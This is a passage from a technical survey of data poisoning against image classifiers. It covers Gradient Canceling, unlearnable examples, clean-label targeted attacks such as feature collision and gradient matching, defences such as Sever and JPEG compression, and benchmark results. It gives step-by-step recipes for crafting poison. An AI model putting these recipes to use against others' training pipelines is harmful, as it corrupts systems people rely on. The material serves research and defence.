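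TGDA needs a suitable surrogate model if the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. Poison crafted on the convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison crafted on the three-layer network itself. Poison crafted on logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

### Gradient Canceling

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) describes an attack called Gradient Canceling, in which the attacker chooses bad weights for the victim model and then searches for poisoned data that makes training converge to those weights. In TGDA, the attacker searches for poisoned data without choosing target weights first.

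The target weights come from GradPC, an attack that directly overwrites a trained model's weights. A poisoner could not do this to the victim's model but can do it to their own copy. GradPC cut the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network by 24.78 points with a relative weight change of 0.5. TGDA had cut accuracy by only 1.11 points with a larger change of 0.74, so it was moving the weights in a much less harmful direction.

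Training can settle at the target weights only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel out there. Let g_D be the average gradient over the clean images at those weights, g_P the average over the poisoned images, and ρ the poisoning ratio. The attack solves

minimise over P: ½ × ‖g_D + ρ × g_P‖₂²

If one entry of g_D is 0.6, the corresponding entry of g_P must be −20 at a ratio of 3%, −6 at 10% and −0.6 at 100%. With less poison, each poisoned image has to pull harder on the weights. The attack works as follows:

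1. Compute g_D at the target weights.
2. Copy a random sample of clean training images, with their labels, as the starting poison.
3. Compute g_P at the target weights, then change the poisoned pixels by gradient descent to reduce the objective. If the attacker wants legal images, clip the pixel values to the permitted range.
4. Repeat step 3, for 1,000 passes in the experiments.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images.

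The target weights stay fixed during steps 1 to 4, so the attacker no longer has to solve a training problem inside the attack. The table compares the accuracy drops, in percentage points, with those of TGDA and gradient matching, which was designed for targeted poisoning.

| Data, model and clean accuracy | Ratio | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 94.95% | 3% | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 |
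| | 10% | 6.28 | 7.62 | 16.40 |
| | 100% | 17.21 | 9.80 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34, 66.65% | 3% | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 |
| | 10% | 6.52 | 7.72 | 16.11 |
| | 100% | 14.33 | 10.85 | 20.15 |
| MNIST, convolutional network, 99.13% | 3% | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 |
| | 10% | 1.31 | 3.80 | 20.10 |
| | 100% | 4.76 | 6.94 | 23.80 |
| MNIST, logistic regression, 92.35% | 3% | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 |
| | 10% | 4.01 | 8.14 | 63.83 |
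| | 100% | 8.97 | 12.13 | 67.01 |

On CIFAR-10, 1,050 poisoned images caused 1,373 extra errors on the 10,000 test images. Logistic regression lost far more accuracy than the neural networks, which fits the earlier finding that simple models are easier to poison.

These figures are for an attacker who knows the architecture and the clean training data. Lu and colleagues trained the victim models from the same random seed for every attack, which makes the comparison between attacks fair but does not show how much the drops in accuracy would vary between training runs.

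### A threshold on the poisoning ratio

Lu and colleagues proved in 2023 that some target weights are out of reach unless the attacker adds enough poison. The argument is simplest for logistic regression with two classes. Let m be the model's score for an image, with the sign chosen so that m is positive when the model is right. Taking the product of the cancelling condition with the target weights reduces each image's gradient to a single number:

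−m / (1 + e^m)

This number is positive for an image that the target model gets wrong, which means that the image pushes training towards smaller weights. It is negative for an image that the model gets right, but never below about −0.278, which it reaches when m is 1.28. Poison can therefore offset at most 0.278 per poisoned image, so the ratio must satisfy

ρ ≥ τ, where τ = (average of −m / (1 + e^m) over the clean images) / 0.278

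If the average is negative, τ is zero. Below τ, no poison can make training settle at the target weights, however extreme its pixel values. Above τ, suitable poison exists if pixel values have no limit. Models that predict numbers by squared error have no such threshold, because a single example can have unlimited influence on the weights if it is extreme enough. In the earlier example with 101 numbers, a large enough poisoned number could move the mean anywhere.

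The threshold limits which weights the attacker can reach, but it does not limit how much accuracy they can remove. Suppose the target model misclassifies 20% of the clean images with m = −4 and classifies the rest correctly with m = 4. The average is then 0.73, and τ is about 261%. Halving all the weights halves every m and lowers τ to about 58%. Dividing the original weights by four lowers τ to zero. Neither change alters any prediction, but the model becomes less confident in its errors, so the clean images counteract the poisoned ones less.

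Lu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with all ten digits. Halving the logistic regression target lowered the estimated threshold from 115% to 54%. It also nearly doubled the accuracy drop at a ratio of 3%, from 22.97 to 44.11 points. For the convolutional network, the threshold fell from 98% to 42%, but the drop at 3% rose only from 9.55 to 12.03 points.

For neural networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because the condition covers only the last layer and the gradients of all earlier layers must also cancel. Even then, training from a random start may settle at different weights where the gradient is also zero.

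The published thresholds are also higher than the theory strictly supports. They use the two-class constant, 0.278, because it predicted the researchers' results better. With ten classes, the constant is about 1.1, which makes the provable threshold roughly a quarter of the published one. For the ResNet-18 target, the published threshold is 129%, so the provable threshold is about 33%.

Both values are far above 3% and 10%, so Gradient Canceling could not have reached its target weights at those ratios. The poisoned models still lost 13.73 and 16.40 points of accuracy, or 63% and 76% of the target model's 21.69-point drop from the clean model.

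### Legal pixel values and the Sever filter

Gradient Canceling can produce pixel values outside the range of clean images. An ordinary image file cannot store such values, and a developer could detect them with a simple range check. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the MNIST convolutional network lost 5.87 points of accuracy at a ratio of 3%, compared with 9.55 without clipping. The ResNet-18 figures appear in the same comparison as the unclipped 9.55, so they probably describe unclipped poison too, and an attacker limited to valid pixel values might do less damage.

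The researchers also tested Sever, a filter that removes suspicious training examples. It computes the gradient of the loss for each example and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. The examples with the most extreme gradients in that direction are probably the ones affecting the model most, so Sever removes them. The table shows the accuracy drops for the MNIST convolutional network, in percentage points.

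| Ratio | Unclipped poison | Unclipped, after Sever | Clipped poison | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At a 3% poisoning ratio, Sever recovered 4.00 points with unclipped poison and 1.51 with clipped poison. It recovered less at higher ratios. This may be because, under the cancelling formula, each image needs a smaller gradient to have the same total effect when there is more poison, so it stands out less.

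In these tests, Sever removed as many examples as the attacker had added. A real developer would have to guess that number and could discard useful clean images or leave poison behind. Sever was still the best of the three defenses compared. With 3% unclipped poison, removing examples with a large estimated influence on the model recovered 0.98 points of accuracy, and training on randomly altered copies of the images recovered 0.16.

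### Classifiers built on a pre-trained network

Many developers download a network that turns images into feature vectors and train only a linear classifier on those vectors. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the downloaded network is trustworthy but an attacker poisons the images used to train the linear classifier. The attacker knows the network's weights, which is realistic when the network is public.

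The researchers adapted Gradient Canceling to this setting. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, it lowered accuracy by 29.54 points when the linear classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, the same dataset as the pre-trained network, and by 39.35 points when it was trained on a different dataset. Both drops are more than twice the 13.73 points for ResNet-18 trained from scratch. One likely reason is that the attacker only has to steer a linear classifier, because the rest of the network does not change.

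However, the poisoned images no longer showed recognisable objects and had much larger pixel values than clean ones. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for differing from clean images, the drops fell to 2.50 and 4.40 points. They then split the attack into three stages:

1. Find bad weights for the linear classifier.
2. Find poisoned feature vectors that would make training settle at those weights.
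3. Find images that look like clean ones but produce those feature vectors.

This attack did more damage than the penalised version, so the low figures of 2.50 and 4.40 points were partly due to a poor search. The third stage may still limit the attacker, because there may be no ordinary-looking image that produces the required features.

### Weak optimisation or a real barrier

In 2023, Gradient Canceling showed that much of deep networks' apparent robustness to poisoning came from the weakness of earlier attacks. With the same network, dataset and poisoning ratio, it raised the accuracy drop from 5.54 to 13.73 points. Changing TGDA to take 20 attacker steps per round instead of one, with a single training step in between, raised its drop on the three-layer MNIST network from 1.50 to 1.71 points but took ten times the computation.

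On ResNet-18, Gradient Canceling aims for target weights that correspond to a drop of 21.69 points, and it is unlikely to do much more damage than that. This may be why raising the ratio from 3% to 100% adds only 4.6 points. A worse target might allow a larger drop, although its threshold would usually be higher. The attack can also cause a larger drop than the target itself, as it did on logistic regression at a ratio of 100%, where accuracy fell by 79.55 points with the halved target and the target corresponded to a drop of 70.87.

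The threshold does limit which weights an attacker can reach. In an example with three training points and a threshold of 67%, Lu and colleagues could not reach the target weights at a poisoning ratio of 52% with any learning rate they tried. When they divided the target weights by 1.1, the threshold fell to 51% and the attack succeeded immediately. Both sets of weights give the same predictions, so the higher threshold for the original weights did not protect accuracy.

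Limits on the poisoned images are a more plausible barrier. Clipping reduced the damage by more than a third on MNIST, and the similarity penalty reduced it by around 90% with pre-trained networks. Attack experiments cannot show how much of this reduction is unavoidable, because a better search may find more harmful images within the same limits.

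## Perturbing the whole training set so that models cannot learn from it

Some poisoning attacks slightly alter every training image and leave all the labels correct, whereas Gradient Canceling adds a small number of heavily altered images to a clean training set. The slightly altered images are called unlearnable examples. The attacker is often the owner of the images, such as a social media company that wants to display its users' photographs without letting competitors train on them. The perturbation is usually limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255, as in evasion attacks, and the attacker need not know which network a developer will train or how. Even so, these attacks can reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to below the 10% expected from random guessing.

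### Two opposite objectives

Let δ_i be the change to training image x_i. The attacker faces the same two-level problem as in the previous section, and solving it directly would mean differentiating through a complete training run. Two papers replaced it with simpler problems. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) chooses δ_i to minimize the loss on the changed image, while *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) chooses it to maximize that loss.

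| | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise over δ and w: Σ loss(f_w(x_i + δ_i), y_i) | maximise over δ: Σ loss(f_w₀(x_i + δ_i), y_i) |
| Surrogate network | Starts untrained, and its weights w change along with the noise | Already trained on clean images, and its weights w₀ stay fixed |
| Limit on each δ_i | L-infinity 8/255 | L-infinity 8/255 |

Huang and colleagues add noise that makes images so easy to classify that a model learns little from them. Their method trains the surrogate for a few steps, uses PGD to lower the loss on each image, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors. Images with almost no loss have little influence on the weights. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class, so noise that raises p from 50% to 99% shrinks the gradient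 from −0.5 to −0.01. The noise can be sample-wise, with a different pattern for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern for all images of a class.

Fowl and colleagues instead run an evasion attack on the training images. They take 250 PGD steps against a ResNet-18 trained on clean data and publish the resulting adversarial examples under their original labels. In a class-targeted version, they perturb all images of one class towards the same wrong class, such as all dogs towards "cat".

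### The accuracy that remains

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 images altered by each of several methods, all with a budget of 8/255.

| Change to the training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
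| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

Adversarial poisoning reduced accuracy to between 6.11% and 10.98% on five architectures, although the attackers had crafted all the images on ResNet-18. Halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 weakened the attack, leaving ResNet-18 with 40.14% accuracy. On ImageNet, the untargeted version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, whereas the class-targeted version reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted version is weaker because, with 1,000 classes, it pushes most images towards a few of them, which makes the perturbations less useful for predicting the labels.

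These figures depend on the training set-up. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports 48.07% for TensorClog, far below the 84.24% above. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.41% for adversarial poisoning, with a standard deviation of 5.41 points over three runs.

The two founding papers reach opposite conclusions about whether adversarial poisoning works. Huang and colleagues tried sample-wise error-maximising noise, made with 20 PGD steps at the same budget, and found that networks still learned normally. Fowl and colleagues used a longer attack, which might explain the difference, but they report that many other attack settings also worked. Later tests support their finding that the method works.

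### How accuracy falls below chance

A score of 6.25%, below the guessing rate, means that the network's errors are systematic, so it must have learned something about the classes.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs with opposite checkerboard patterns, adversarial poisoning puts the cat pattern into training photographs of dogs, which keep the label "dog". A new network trained on these photographs learns that the pattern indicates a dog, so it labels clean photographs of cats as dogs.

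In Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted experiments, when the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network mistook clean cats for dogs. It classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals. When the researchers relabelled each altered image with the wrong class the surrogate had given it, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. A developer could not easily use this relabelling as a defence, because it requires the surrogate network.

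### The shortcut explanation

To find what all these attacks have in common, Yu and colleagues gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The classifier fitted 100% of the perturbations from DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise and class-targeted adversarial poisoning, and 91.5% of those from the untargeted version. A linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations therefore offer a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the training labels but is missing from clean test images.

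To test whether a shortcut is enough, Yu and colleagues made perturbations without looking at any images:

1. Assign each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and draw random points around it, one for each image.
2. Repeat each coordinate to fill an 8 × 8 patch, and assemble the patches into a picture.
3. Scale the picture down to an L2 size of about 1.30 for CIFAR-10, and add it to an image of that class.

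A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data reached 13.54% accuracy. Generating the perturbations took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. Without the patches, networks trained with random cropping and flipping learned normally.

There is strong evidence that linear shortcuts are enough to make a training set unlearnable, but they are not necessary. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive noise, in which a fixed formula computes each value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached only 13.77% accuracy. A small convolutional network can still separate the perturbations, so the results are still consistent with a broader explanation that networks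 tend to rely on any simple cue, linear or not.

Networks trained on poisoned data can learn more than the shortcut that the perturbations provide. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze all but the last layer of poisoned networks and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. With adversarial poisoning, accuracy rose to as much as 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random frozen layers. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, it reached only 39.56%. This matters for privacy because a poisoned network may still contain information about the owner's images. Retraining the last layer isn't a practical way to recover accuracy, however, because Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% by training a network on 5,000 clean images alone.

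The shortcut explanation also does not predict accuracy below chance. In adversarial poisoning, the shortcut consists partly of real features of the wrong class, which explains the systematic errors. The synthetic patches used by Yu and colleagues resemble no class, and accuracy with them was slightly above chance.

### What happens when some images are clean

A developer who collects photographs from many sources will usually have some unaltered ones. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when only part of the training set is poisoned, and when the developer discards the poisoned part. Huang and colleagues used sample-wise noise in their experiments.

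| Poisoned share | Huang: clean part only | Huang: clean part plus error-minimising noise | Fowl: clean part only | Fowl: clean part plus adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | – | – |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 90% | – | – | 82.30% | 85.34% |
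| 100% | – | 19.93% | – | 6.25% |

Almost all of the accuracy loss occurs as the poisoned share rises from 90% to 100%. When a tenth of the images are clean, the network needs real features to classify them, and the poisoned images do little harm. The method is therefore a weak way to lower overall accuracy unless the attacker can poison nearly every image. Adversarial poisoning of 80% of the training set lowers accuracy by about six points. Gradient Canceling lowered it by more than twice as much with a poisoned share of 2.9%, though its attacker knew more and could distort the images more freely.

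The owner of the images may still be satisfied, since the developer gains little by using them. Protection also works when an owner alters every image of one class. When Yu and colleagues applied error-minimising noise to a single CIFAR-10 class, the network classified 2.4% of that class correctly and 94.6% of the others. In a face recognition test by Huang and colleagues, 50 of 10,575 people protected their photographs. The network recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. It could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned useful general features from the other faces. Fowl and colleagues lowered the recognition rate for protected people from 16% to 8%.

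*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) claims that its method lowers accuracy even when unlearnable images are mixed with clean ones. Training on a clean half of the data gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding an unlearnable half lowered it to 69.68%. In earlier results, adding the unlearnable half changed accuracy by less than a point, so this 21-point loss needs independent confirmation.

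### Recovering accuracy from altered images

Adversarial training is an obvious countermeasure because each clean image lies within 8/255 of its altered version. A network that gives the same label to everything within that distance of the altered image will also classify the clean one correctly. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01% against class-targeted poisoning. None of the other defences they tried, including random noise, smoothing and mixing images together, brought accuracy above 25%.

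*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that minimises the loss of a network undergoing adversarial training:

minimise over w and δ: Σ max over r of loss(f_w(x_i + δ_i + r), y_i)

Here r is the change that adversarial training makes to the image. The protection depended on the developer's training settings. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed those settings and reached 87.07% accuracy, almost matching the 87.16% that adversarial training gives on clean data. Wang and colleagues reached only 59.12% against the same method. The higher figure matters more to a data owner, because developers can choose their settings.

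Adversarial training lowers accuracy here too. The drop was seven points on clean CIFAR-10 images in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Countermeasures that need less computation remove the perturbation before training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced orthogonal projection, which trains a linear classifier on the altered images and then removes the directions it uses from every image. For CIFAR-10, this removes at most 10 of 3,072 dimensions. Training on the resulting images gave 89.98% accuracy against class-wise error-minimising noise, but only 14.74% against adversarial poisoning, whose sample-wise patterns are harder for the linear classifier to isolate.

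*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) counters these perturbations with ordinary compression. Converting images to greyscale removes smooth colour patterns, and JPEG compression removes fine-grained ones. Across 12 attacks, this method restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average. A newer countermeasure, ECLIPSE, purifies the training images with a diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the DUNE attack, compared these countermeasures on the same ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 set-up. CUDA applies the same filter to every image in a class.

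| Poisoning method | No defence | Adversarial training | Projection | Greyscale | JPEG | ECLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 18.26% | 69.72% | 64.37% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.07% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 31.41% | 82.81% | 46.35% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 86.33% |
| Synthetic patches | 22.73% | 81.19% | 89.73% | 67.83% | 79.50% | 84.58% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.68% | 83.80% | 29.45% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 87.16% |
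| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.81% | 59.12% | 30.18% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 82.05% |
| CUDA | 25.48% | 49.32% | 28.66% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 34.18% |
| DUNE | 13.26% | 24.96% | 12.81% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 57.49% |

No countermeasure works against every attack, but a developer with some clean images to test on can try several and keep the best. For 11 of the 12 older attacks in the full comparison, at least one of seven defences restored accuracy to 82% or more. The exception was CUDA, where accuracy reached 72.02% with COIN, a defence designed against it.

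A developer may also be able to detect that the images have been altered. According to *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), a linear network can fit a poisoned training set but only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10, so an unusually good linear fit is a warning sign.

### Newer attacks and certificates

DUNE perturbs each image by up to 8/255 to push it towards a fixed wrong class, using five surrogate networks to craft the perturbation. It also shifts the red, green and blue levels of all images in a class by fixed amounts. Smooth colour shifts survive JPEG compression, and fine-grained perturbations survive conversion to greyscale.

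Wang and colleagues limit the colour shift with measures of visual similarity instead of the 8/255 budget, so DUNE can change colours more than most competing methods can. The colour shift accounts for most of DUNE's resistance to JPEG compression. Compression restored accuracy to 80.65% when the colour shift was left out, but to only 31.93% when the colour shift was used without the fine-grained perturbation. A developer who knows about the shift can partly cancel it by normalising the colour channels of each image before compression. This raised accuracy to 67.97%, higher than any of the seven standard defences achieved.

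*When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that earlier unlearnable examples lose their effect when the developer starts from a pre-trained network instead of random weights, probably because such a network already has useful features and depends less on a shortcut. The paper proposes a method that keeps perturbations within 8/255 and reports that the protection holds on a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, even with common data augmentations. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, lists another 2026 method built to withstand augmentation.

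Data owners have to publish their data before anyone trains on it, so they would prefer a guarantee that it is protected. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) offers a certificate called (q, η)-learnability. It guarantees that, with probability at least q, a classifier whose weights come from a specified set has a clean test accuracy of at most η. A lower η means better protection, and the paper also presents a way to craft noise that lowers it.

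The certificate covers only that set of weights, and a developer can use a training method that produces weights outside it. The paper acknowledges that the set may need to expand to include weights from adversarial training. It also leaves sample-wise noise to future work, although orthogonal projection works best at removing class-wise noise. An owner therefore has no proof yet that the images will stay unlearnable under the countermeasures developers already use.

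## Poisoning aimed at one chosen test image

Targeted poisoning changes a few training images so that the trained classifier mislabels one particular test image, which the attacker never alters. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies photographs of luggage. An attacker wants the system to classify their own suitcase as safe and can alter a small part of the training set. Human reviewers check every training image, but the altered ones look normal and keep their correct labels. The system passes its usual accuracy tests and works properly until it misclassifies the attacker's suitcase as safe.

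An attacker who controlled the labels could add the photograph of the suitcase to the training set with the label "safe". The clean-label attacks below achieve a similar effect with correctly labelled images of other objects. Most of them alter existing training images instead of adding new ones, so the poison percentages are shares of the whole training set.

### Feature collision

The last layer of a network classifies an image from a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute, called its features. In feature collision, the attacker makes an image that people see as one class but whose features match those of the target. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a base image b of the class that they want the target t to receive. With φ(x) for the features of image x, the poisoned image is the x that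 solves

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖₂² + β × ‖x − b‖₂²

The first term moves the image towards the target in feature space, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base image. A larger β makes the poison look more natural but leaves its features further from the target's.

Suppose that t is a fish and b is a dog. A person labels the poisoned image "dog", but its features are those of the fish. If the developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer, that layer's boundary has to rotate to put the poisoned image on the dog side. The nearby fish usually ends up on the dog side too.

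Shafahi and colleagues tested this on an Inception v3 network whose last layer they retrained on 1,800 clean photographs of dogs and fish. They attacked 1,099 test images, using one poisoned image per attack, and every attack succeeded. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. Limiting the change to 2 brightness levels out of 255 did not lower the success rate. The attacker knew the network's weights but not the clean training images. The test favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned image.

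The attack is much harder when the developer retrains all the layers. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned image failed because the early layers adjusted and moved the image's features back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image and blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, which made it hard for the network to separate the target from all of them. About 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. With planes as targets and frogs as bases, the attack succeeded on 53% of random planes and 70% of the 50 planes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

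### Surrounding the target

An attacker who does not have the victim's weights has to compute features on a surrogate network, and the victim's network may compute different features for the same poisoned image. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) therefore use several poisoned images, chosen so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear classifier that gives all the poisoned images the same label must also give that label to any weighted average of their features. The attack is called Convex Polytope.

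Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found that this attack tends to leave the target near the edge of the surrounded region. Their own attack fixes the weights of the average so that the target is at the centre of the k poisoned images:

minimise ‖φ(t) − (1/k) × Σ φ(p_j)‖₂² / ‖φ(t)‖₂², with each p_j within ε of its base image

With several surrogates, the attacker adds up this expression over all of them.

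For example, suppose a network has two features and the target is at (2, 2). Poisoned images at (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 5) satisfy Convex Polytope's condition, because the target is halfway between the first two. But if the victim's network moves the target to (2, 1.9), the target falls outside the triangle formed by the three images. Images at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 4) have their average at the target, and the same shift leaves the target well inside their triangle.

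Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. Crafting five poisoned images on 18 surrogates took 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope.

### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

Feature collision and its successors work best when the victim's features stay nearly fixed, but a network's features change throughout training when it is trained from scratch. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes an attack that simulates a few training steps and differentiates through them, and reports that it was the first clean-label attack to succeed against a network trained from scratch. According to Geiping and colleagues, crafting the poison took as much computation as 8,893 ordinary training passes over the data.

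Geiping and colleagues found a less expensive method, gradient matching. If the attacker could add the target t to the training set with the wrong label y′, the gradient of its loss would steer the weights towards that label. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. Let

g_t = ∇_w loss(f_w(t), y′)

g_P = Σ ∇_w loss(f_w(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

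where δ_i is the change to training image x_i. The attack minimises 1 − cos(g_t, g_P), with each δ_i within an L-infinity budget:

1. Train or download a clean network and keep its weights fixed. Choose some training images of class y′.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each.
3. Shift, crop and flip the images at random, as the developer probably will during training. Compute g_P, adjust the pixels to bring it closer in direction to g_t, and clip the changes to the budget.
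4. Repeat step 3 for 250 steps. Run the whole search from eight random starts and keep the best set of images.

For example, in a network with two weights, g_t might be (0, 1) and the gradient of the clean images (1, −0.1). A training step with learning rate η then raises the loss for the attacker's label by 0.1η, so the network moves away from that label. If the poison adds (0, 0.3), the total gradient is (1, 0.2), and the step lowers that loss by 0.2η instead.

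Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss for the wrong label falls at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. But the attacker aligns them for only one set of weights, and the victim's training passes through many others, so the evidence that alignment carries over is experimental. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the average cosine between g_t and the gradient of the training batches stayed positive throughout training, whereas in a clean one it became negative.

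The table compares success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each rate covers ten target images, with eight victim models trained from scratch for each target. The attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of its training images.

| Victim and L-infinity budget | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision | *MetaPoison* |
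|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 32/255 | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.50% | 35.00% |
| ResNet-18, 16/255 | 90.00% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 42.50% |

The random shifts and flips in step 3 matter when the developer also shifts and flips the training images. Including them raised the attack's success rate against such a developer from 32.5% to 91.25%. Against a developer who trained on unmodified images, the attack always succeeded even without them.

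Gradient matching also succeeded on ImageNet against 80% of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, with 0.05% of the training images (about 640) poisoned and a budget of 8/255. Crafting the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. They tested a single target, with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 32/255. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

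### A common benchmark

Published success rates for these attacks depend heavily on the test conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original experiments and changed one condition at a time in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but only 4% against a ResNet-18 and 7% with changes limited to 8/255. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 88% to under 20% when the victim used ordinary training methods.

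Both attacks are also sensitive to the exact target image. When the researchers flipped the target horizontally after crafting the poison, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and Convex Polytope 40%. This seriously limits an attacker who wants a physical object misclassified. Aghakhani and colleagues partly overcame the problem by averaging the features of several photographs of the object. With five photographs of a car instead of one, the success rate on views they had not used rose by over 16 percentage points, to 49.56%.

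The percentage of training images poisoned is, on its own, a poor measure of the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this percentage at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the Convex Polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while the feature collision attack's rose from 46% to 78%.

They then built a benchmark with a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255, randomly chosen targets and 100 trials per test. In the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, freezes it and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. A white-box attacker has the victim's frozen network, a ResNet-18. In the black-box case, the attacker uses the same poison, crafted on the ResNet-18, against victims with two other architectures. In the from-scratch test, 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned,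 and the success rate is averaged over three architectures.

For TinyImageNet, the victim freezes a network trained on half of the classes and trains a new last layer on data from the other half, which includes 250 poisoned images. The from-scratch test also uses 250 poisoned images (0.25% of the training set) but runs only 25 trials. The last two attacks in the table are backdoors, which also need a trigger in the test image.

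| Attack | CIFAR-10 fine-tuning, white-box | CIFAR-10 fine-tuning, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet fine-tuning, white-box | TinyImageNet fine-tuning, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
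| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the best attack in the white-box fine-tuning tests. Its lead over gradient matching when models are trained from scratch on TinyImageNet is less certain, because each rate has a standard error of about 10 points. The smaller white-box figures are also uncertain, since an appendix to the benchmark gives 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope on CIFAR-10, instead of 22% and 33%.

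### What knowledge is worth to a poisoner

Poisoning attacks succeed far less often when the attacker cannot access the victim's frozen network. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 100% to 10.5%, and every other attack succeeds 2% of the time or less.

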